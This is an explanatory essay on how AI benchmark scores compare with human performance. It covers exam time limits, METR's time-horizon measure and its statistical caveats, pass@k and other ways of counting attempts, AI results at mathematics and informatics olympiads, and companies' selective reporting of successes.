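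The teams at MIT worked on problems from the three easier tiers, and there is no human score from a timed test on Tier 4. Even so, a model that solves 40 of the 41 hardest problems would beat teams that solved a fifth of an easier set in an afternoon, so the AI is now clearly ahead in such a contest.

The answer is less clear if people have as long as they like. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked these problems, and as a group they could presumably solve nearly all of the problems given enough days. Humans and the AI would then both score close to 100%, and the benchmark could show only that the AI is much faster.

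In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four convenient features: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and being a test on which human experts still beat AI. In September, Epoch AI announced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The time limit now applies to the machine, while mathematicians had as long as they wanted before the set was put together. But people score zero by design, because any problem they had already solved was left out. A single AI solution would be a real achievement, but results on this set cannot show how humans and AI compare on mathematics in general.

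### When the model runs out of time

Models can be slow to answer. Since 2024, developers have improved them by letting them write out long chains of reasoning first. In an early example from Stanford HAI, o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but o1 was 30 times slower. A strict enough time limit would remove that gain.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) examined whether models could finish a real exam within its time limit. It collected 664 mathematics problems from Korea's national college entrance exam, which gives students 100 minutes. It estimated how long each model would take to answer a full exam one question after another, using the model's average response times on easier and harder questions plus a fixed allowance for processing. By this estimate, some reasoning models would not finish in time. The estimate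 depends on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model, so the same model could finish in time on one computer and run over on another.

A test paper has 30 questions, which leaves 200 seconds for each. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote an average of 8,842 tokens per question on the harder part of the collection, so it would have to produce about 44 tokens a second to finish in time. The models wrote about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of students who got a question wrong, so a question that 90% of students missed would take about 8,000 more tokens than one that 10% missed.

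The students' results also reflect the time limit. Park and colleagues have error rates for 339 of the questions, based on hundreds of thousands of students. Of the five very hard questions they list as examples, four were number 30 on their exam paper and one was number 29. Examiners probably put the hardest questions last on purpose, but students also reach them with the least time left. We can't tell from the error rates how many students would have solved them with another half hour.

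The students' test also differed from the models' in question format. Of the 339 questions, 203 were originally multiple choice, and the students could see the options. Park and colleagues turned these into short-answer questions for the models so that they could not score by guessing. To check whether this affected their findings, the researchers separately analysed the 136 questions that had always required a short answer. With reasoning turned on, the models got 85% of the easy ones, 78% of the medium ones and 59% of the hard ones right, compared with 83%, 70% and 59% on the full set.

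Two models also answered the 203 questions with the options restored. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored around 20% with the options, which is what random guessing among five would give, and in single digits without them. The main findings about how reasoning helps on easy and hard questions held up in both checks. But a model's short-answer score is not directly comparable with the students' results, because the students could gain marks by guessing.

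### One score or a whole curve

A score obtained under one time limit can be quite different from the score under another. Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the same 339 questions with several amounts of reasoning.

| GPT-5.1 setting | Average tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no working | 13 | 8.8% |
| Reasoning off, working allowed | 691 | 15.0% |
| Low reasoning | 1,916 | 73.7% |
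| Medium reasoning | 3,933 | 90.0% |
| High reasoning | 6,587 | 93.2% |

Going from low to medium reasoning doubles the length of the model's output and adds 16 points, while going from medium to high adds only 3. A test run only at low reasoning would suggest that the model can hardly do the exam. Medium reasoning does almost as well as high with 40% fewer tokens, which a test run only at high reasoning would not show. More reasoning can also lower the score. The model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 74.9% to 67.6% when its instructions let it show its working, although it wrote almost twice as much.

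Comparing models with people requires a curve of score against time for each, and the human curve is harder to get. Researchers can rerun a model at five settings overnight, but a person who has solved a problem in one hour cannot try it afresh with four hours. Testing a separate group under each limit solves this but requires more participants. Researchers can use fewer people by recording their progress during one long session and noting their scores after one hour, two hours and so on. This probably understates what people could do under a short limit, because someone who has all day may spend the first hour reading, and would work differently with only an hour.

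If the curves meet, they do so at a budget called the crossing point. For RE-Bench in 2024, it lay between 2 and 32 hours of labour, and the AI scored higher below it while people scored higher above it. The useful comparison is the one on the same side of the crossing point as the real work. A company that could spare only two hours for a task would have done better with the AI, but if it could spend 32 hours and did not mind waiting, it would have done better with people. Because the two scores are nearly equal close to the crossing point, small measurement errors can move it a long way, so it is better reported as a range than as an exact number of hours.

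The crossing also depends on whether time is measured as clock time or as labour. In clock time, the AI's 32-hour result on RE-Bench could arrive after two hours, so people would need longer to catch up than they do when time is measured as labour. Better models also move the crossing towards longer budgets, and eventually people may not overtake the AI at any budget tested so far. Extending the curves past the longest budget tested is guesswork. People who are behind but still improving after eight hours might overtake the AI by the end of the week, or they might stop improving.

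Some developers already publish time alongside scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The newer model scores higher in less time, so the choice between the two is easy. Comparing either with an office worker would also require knowing what the worker gets done in 40 minutes and in 75.

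## What does it mean to say an AI can do a task that takes people hours?

It usually means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The AI may finish in minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that take people much less time. Many such claims rest on the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). RE-Bench gave both people and AI systems a time budget, whereas the time horizon uses human time to measure difficulty. A task that takes people four hours counts as harder than one that takes them ten minutes, however long the AI spends on it.

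### From timed people to a time horizon

Before an update in November 2026, METR's set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get from these tasks to a horizon:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and this average is the task's human time.
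2. The AI attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon.

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. If h is the 50% horizon, t is a task's human time and b is the slope of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

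p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and p is 50%. Each time the human time doubles, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), falls by b. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p)) / b)

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 5 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.6 is about 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour, or 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon.

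| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

So one person could say that this AI does five-hour tasks, and another that it does one-hour tasks, and they would disagree only about how often it has to succeed. Real horizons can be even further apart. In an analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. (METR's version of the formula uses natural logarithms throughout, which would turn a slope of 0.6 into 0.87.)

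A 50% success rate could mean that the AI always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task half of the time. Usually the result is somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer might learn which tasks not to give it, but could not predict whether it would succeed at the mixed ones.

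Some work needs much higher reliability. In a January 2026 note for METR on what the time horizon can and cannot show, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon from its current tasks. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with flaws in far fewer than 1% of them, because a handful of broken tasks would keep every model below 99%.

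### Whose hours are they?

The people METR times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with little or no background knowledge. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to fix a bug that the program's regular maintainer could fix in 30 minutes. METR would count this as a two-hour task, but for a company that employs the maintainer, it is a half-hour task. The AI also starts without background knowledge, so the test compares it fairly with newcomers, but makes its horizon look too long when the comparison is with experienced staff. Kwa's note doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed.

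METR averages completion times with the geometric mean, which has the opposite effect. The geometric mean of two completion times is the square root of their product. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5. Times vary a lot from person to person, and Kwa estimated that using the arithmetic mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

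METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If two people finish a task in 2 hours each and a third gives up after 6, the recorded human time is 2 hours, even though the third person would have needed more than 6. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The AI's performance is the same in that version, but the tasks it solves count as longer.

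For many of the longest tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 20 hours could therefore take 5 hours or 80.

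The kind of work matters more than any of these choices. In a note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer work, such as clicking through a program's menus, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models are bad at reading the screen. An AI with a five-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes in visual work. A claim that an AI can do five-hour tasks is therefore incomplete without the type of task.

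### Are longer tasks harder for an AI?

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

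Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but almost not at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 25 minutes was, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes them 3. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, so it fits a straight line through this flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, it gave better predictions than the straight line for tasks they had left out of the fitting.

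Because of the flat stretch, equal jumps on METR's chart can reflect different amounts of improvement in the AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a tenfold increase, as is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the first takes a much smaller improvement, because tasks in the 3-to-30-minute range are all about equally hard. This mostly affects older models, whose horizons were in that range. There could also be a flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, which would affect newer models, but there aren't yet enough of those tasks to check.

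Outside METR's software tasks, the link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found little connection in understanding videos and across a broad range of paid work. Kwa gives another example from SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa did not know why. For work like this, a time horizon would not mean much.

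### Why the trend is more reliable than any one horizon

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. It first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margins grow as models improve, because few tasks are long enough for the best models to fail.

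In this range, the choice of curve can even make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. When METR took Opus 4.6's real results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve has to slope gently to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a gentle slope stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

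A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Doing so cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

The rate of growth is much less sensitive to such choices. If a different averaging method makes every task 25% longer, every AI's horizon rises by 25%, and the time horizons take to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by more than 10%. Fast growth also makes errors less important for forecasts. METR's original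 data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, if every horizon were 40% too high, AI would reach any given horizon less than four months later than the chart predicts.

This reasoning works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If METR had overestimated only the long ones, recent models would look too good and progress would look too fast. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this problem because most long tasks have no measured human time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The evidence for rapid growth is still strong, because horizons have risen from seconds to hours, far more than any of these errors could explain. Nguyen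 and Fithian, who criticise how METR estimates horizons, do not dispute the exponential growth.

### People have a time horizon too

A 50% horizon uses a round number as the success threshold for AI, rather than the rate at which people succeed. People also fail more often on longer tasks. Fitting the same curve to METR's human attempts gives people a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes.

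An alternative measure therefore drops the fixed 50% and looks for the task length at which the AI and people succeed equally often. Let h₁ and b₁ be the AI's 50% horizon and slope, and h₂ and b₂ those of people. The two curves meet at a length t, where

log₂ t = (b₁ × log₂ h₁ − b₂ × log₂ h₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

GPT-5's success rate fell faster than people's as tasks got longer, with a slope of 0.58 per doubling of task length compared with 0.39. By the formula, the two success rates are equal for tasks of about four and a half hours. GPT-5 did better than METR's human participants on tasks shorter than that and worse on longer ones.

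By late 2025, this meeting point had been doubling every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon had been doubling every 7 months. The meeting point grows faster because its denominator is b₁ − b₂, the difference between the two slopes. As the AI's slope gets closer to the human slope, the curves become almost parallel, and a small improvement in the AI moves the meeting point very far. Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40, had a curve that met the human one at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, while its 50% horizon was less than five hours.

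The 800,000-year figure isn't a literal estimate, because it extrapolates far beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take about a day. It also depends heavily on the human baseline. The human curve predicts that people would succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could complete 50% of them, the meeting point for the same model would drop to 36 minutes.

METR has objected to using its human failure rates in this way. It asked people to work as quickly as possible, and its pay rules gave them too little reason to persist with a hard task, so some gave up on tasks that they could have finished. That is a serious problem for the alternative measure, which depends on human failures reflecting ability. But the measure does compare how likely an AI and a person are to succeed at a given task, which is what people want to know when they hear that an AI matches humans.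 The ordinary horizon doesn't make that comparison, so no particular number of hours marks "human level". An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours could be ahead of people or behind them on five-hour tasks, depending on whether people succeed at 30% of them or 90%.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended.

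On tasks with a checkable answer, AI time horizons have kept growing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when they doubled every seven months. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the upward trend.

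The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

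Part of the difference probably comes from how companies train their models. If software can check an answer automatically, a company can have a model attempt the task many times and reinforce whatever works. This has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics, but it is harder to do when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Companies could also train on any task that METR can mark automatically, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build an automatically marked test without overestimating how well AI does at real work.

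In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from its own everyday work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What happens inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI also published data on the tasks its researchers give AI agents in their own work, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates at which agents completed these tasks without anyone stepping in.

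| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over these months, so the rise may partly reflect better choices of task. In October, the type of task made more difference than its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. That gap is 54 points, compared with 11 points between the two task lengths.

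Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two posts are consistent, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail at about two thirds of those that take an afternoon or a full day. But a reader who saw only the September post could easily overestimate the agents' reliability.

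Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. By Naam's calculation, the horizon at 80% success is 33 times longer on METR's scale than in OpenAI's internal use.

The OpenAI side of this comparison is plausible. Naam's figures imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, and a rough check gives about 16 minutes. The check treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's curve through the two October success rates.

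The other side is weaker because Naam used estimates instead of a METR measurement. The estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A rough check can start from the reported 50% horizon of a working week, or 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter, as in the invented example and for Opus 4.6, it would be 4 to 8 hours, which is 15 to 40 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon. So a large gap is likely, and a factor of 33 is within the range, but the data don't support such an exact number.

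A gap this large shows that a company can't take a horizon from METR's chart and expect its own AI agents to handle tasks of that length. It doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong, because the two horizons measure different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to pass, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or turn out to be impossible. The hours may also be counted differently. If OpenAI's figures refer to researchers who already know the code, a job they would do in one hour might count as three or four on METR's scale.

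Naam also argued that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend. Whether that is true depends on the success rate. Drawing the same rough curve for March and October gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures come from fitting a curve to two points and extending it to tasks shorter than either, so data on short tasks could change them considerably, especially in the bottom row. As they stand, they support Naam's view at the 80% success level, where the horizon hardly grew in seven months. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest rate but faster than the seven-month doubling in the original chart.

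## How does the number of attempts change the result?

Allowing more attempts tends to help an AI more than a person, because software can easily produce thousands of them. Requiring every attempt to succeed tends to hurt an AI whose results vary from one run to the next. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether the same AI beats people or loses badly to them.

### Five ways to count

There are several common ways to turn repeated attempts into a score:

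- **Single attempt:** the AI tries each task once, and that result counts.
- **Pass@k:** a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the same as the single-attempt score.
- **Success on all k attempts:** a task counts only if every one of k attempts succeeds.
- **Majority vote:** the AI tries several times and submits the answer that came up most often.
- **Best-of-n:** the AI makes n attempts, and a selection step picks one to submit. The selector can be a program, another model or a person.

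Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. A person always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| What counts as solving a task | AI | Person | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| At least one success in five | 92 | 50 | +42 |
| Majority vote of five, if wrong answers all differ | 71 | 50 | +21 |
| Majority vote of five, if wrong answers are all the same | 32 | 50 | −18 |
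| Five successes in five | 1 | 50 | −49 |

The AI has a 40% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task. The probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it succeeds at least once on about 92% of tasks. It succeeds all five times on about 1% of tasks (0.4⁵). The person's score stays the same regardless of the number of attempts, because they get the same result each time they try a given task.

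With majority vote, the result depends on whether the AI repeats the same mistake. The right answer needs only two votes to win if every mistake is different, but at least three if the AI keeps making the same one. With best-of-n, the result depends on the selector. Picking at random would leave the AI's score at 40, and a selector that always recognised a right answer would raise it to 92.

The single-attempt score of 40 doesn't show that the AI could solve every task given enough attempts, while the person could never solve half of them. It also doesn't show that the AI is unreliable on every task. A second AI that always solved the same 40% of tasks would get the same single-attempt score, but it would also score 40 under every other rule. Real systems are usually a mixture of the two, as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks.

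### Estimating pass@k

One could measure pass@5 by running five attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded, but this gives only a yes or no per task, and the result would change a lot from one round of testing to the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses a steadier method. The tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k and often much larger, and counts the number of correct ones, c. Then

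pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k attempts that can be drawn from all n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) is the number of those sets that contain only failures. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a randomly drawn set has no success, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it has at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every set includes a success, so the estimate is 1. The tester calculates this estimate for each task and averages the results.

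The shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the tester runs it twice. Both methods give 0% if the two attempts fail and 100% if they succeed, and each of these outcomes happens a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, one attempt succeeds, and the shortcut gives 75% while the proper formula gives 100%. On average, the shortcut therefore gives 62.5% and the proper formula gives the true 75%.

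Averaging across tasks too early causes the opposite error. The AI that always solves the same 40% of tasks has a real pass@5 of 40%, but putting its average success rate of 40% into the shortcut gives a pass@5 of 92%.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the probability that all k attempts succeed. C(c, k) is the number of sets of k attempts that contain only successes, so the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

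### Who recognises the right answer?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 50 of 200 attempts right. Its pass@1 is 25%, and by the formula its pass@10 is about 95%. That pass@10 doesn't by itself show mastery, because someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with four options would have a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%.

Pass@k describes real use only where there is a way to identify the right answer. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run ten programs and keep the one that passes. A mathematician can use the proof checker Lean to check a hundred formal proofs. But a patient who receives ten different diagnoses, one of them correct, is hardly better off than before without a way to tell which one it is.

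Sometimes a person can recognise the right answer, but only with time and effort. If a lawyer has to read ten draft contracts to find the sound one, the comparison should include the reading time, which may be longer than writing a contract would have taken.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics lets contestants submit up to 50 programs per problem and counts their best result on each part of the problem, so its rules resemble pass@50. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 contest, where it had the same ten hours for six problems as the students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the results.

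o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, far more than it could submit. OpenAI's engineers had therefore designed a selection procedure. The system ran the candidates on 256 inputs made up by the model and grouped together programs that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups with a learned measure of quality and penalties for failed tests, and then submitted programs from the best groups, beginning with the hardest parts.

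| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used | 395.64 |

With 50 submissions, o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile, about average among the contestants. With 10,000, it would have just passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points. The model could write gold-medal programs but not pick them out from the thousands of others.

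The higher submission limit would barely help people. To use fifty submissions on each of six problems, a student would have to submit 300 programs in ten hours, or one every two minutes, and hardly any student could write programs that fast. Nearly all of the 149 points that o1-ioi gained would therefore add to its lead over people.

With a limit of 10,000 submissions, the AI also doesn't have to identify the right program itself, because the contest's official grader scores every submission. The score of 362 is therefore relevant to a programmer who already has a complete set of tests for the program they want, while 213 is a better guide for one who has only a few examples.

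OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This selection step was very simple, without the groups, the learned measure of quality or the division of problems into parts. o3 still beat the score that its predecessor had needed 10,000 submissions to reach.

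This is partly because o3 had learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program alongside the fast one and compared their answers before finishing. Much of the selection now happened within a single attempt, so counting attempts leaves it out. Students also test drafts before submitting them, so a limit on submissions does not limit how many ideas either side can try.

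More attempts still help newer models. On the 2025 contest, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points within 2,000 generated programs and 507.66 within 5,000. The model worked in rounds of 40 candidates and could see the official verdicts on its earlier submissions, so its later attempts built on earlier ones, as a student's would. The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply here.

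### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2025

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with full marks on the same five. The two companies disclosed different details about how their models produced the solutions.

According to the announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with the same time limit as the students and no tools or internet. The Decoder reported that three former Olympiad winners graded the proofs independently. OpenAI's team told Scientific American that it had increased the model's thinking time to hours. The conditions OpenAI listed did not include how many attempts it ran in parallel or how it chose among them.

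Google DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators grade its solutions. The company said that its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, but it did not say how many.

The organisers said they could not validate the companies' methods. Graders can establish that a proof is correct, but they can't tell from the proof whether it was the model's first attempt or its thousandth.

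The unreported number of attempts matters because the score of 35 points was just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out. It also argued that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Suppose a system had an 80% chance of solving each of the five on a single attempt. It would solve all five in only about 33% of sittings (0.8⁵) and would usually miss gold. With four attempts at each problem and a perfect way of choosing the best one, it would solve all five 99% of the time. The actual chances are unknown, but a gold medal is consistent with either setup.

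The best-of-n objection is that a student submits one solution to each problem, while an AI can submit the best of many attempts. An AI that does this is more like the team in Tao's example, whose leader submits the best of six solutions, than like a single contestant. A fair comparison might be with the best result from a group of people.

### When parallel attempts are fair

One can reply that parallel search is part of how the system works. Students are allowed to try five approaches on scrap paper and write up the one that succeeds. An AI that explores five approaches at once and submits one solution does much the same thing faster.

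This reply is convincing if the system chooses its own answer. If a person picks out the correct attempt, or an official grader's verdicts show which one is correct, the system deserves only part of the credit for the result. By this standard, o1-ioi earned 213 points by itself and 362 with the grader's help.

The attempts also have to be available in the target conditions, and the comparison has to include their price. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for a contest but sells customers the answer from only one, the contest score doesn't measure the performance customers can buy.

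Finally, the company has to decide on the procedure beforehand and report the result whatever it is. If it runs the whole system twice and publishes only the better result, it adds a second attempt that wasn't part of the system.

According to Google DeepMind's description, its system met the first of these requirements because it combined the solutions itself. The published conditions for OpenAI's model don't show whether it did too. Outsiders can't work out from either company's announcement how often the same system would win gold if it took the exam again.

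### Full marks in 2026

The dispute over what it takes to reach gold matters less now. At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems for a perfect score of 42. Chen adds that it was the lightest model in its family at the time. Huawei also announced a perfect score for one of its models, according to Al-Bilad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026).

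AI can solve a complete set of Olympiad problems, including the hardest, but full marks don't show whether a model needed one attempt per problem or a thousand, or how often it would repeat the result. RedNote said it would release dots-note-3.0 openly. Other researchers could then run it a hundred times on the same six problems and publish its single-attempt score, its pass@k and how often it succeeds on every attempt.

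Scores also no longer separate the best systems, since a model that solves every problem on its first attempt gets the same score as one that finds each proof only after an enormous search. The number of attempts, the time and the cost now distinguish them better.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Selective reporting has the same effect as making extra attempts without counting them. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of full marks in a contest, and only those that succeed announce their results. Each company would usually fail, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will announce a perfect score. The calculation is the same as for pass@10, but readers see only the success and take it for the result of a single attempt. The team that quietly withdraws in Tao's thought experiment has the same effect.

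A company can also try many problems and publish only those that it solves. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and estimated what the solutions cost to find. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions from 12 problems and ten solutions from 500 would have led to the same announcement. Either would be remarkable, but the first would give a mathematician much more reason to expect the AI to solve the next problem.

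OpenAI disclosed more about its much larger release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. So the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

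Even this rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions in special cases. Full solutions therefore cover about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000 that the model tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the 4,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

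| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The figure of 4,000 largely resolves this objection, since it implies that the model produced nothing publishable on about 91% of the problems. Marcus also asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go or through repeated rounds of checking and correction. The figure doesn't show which, because it doesn't include the number of attempts made on each problem.

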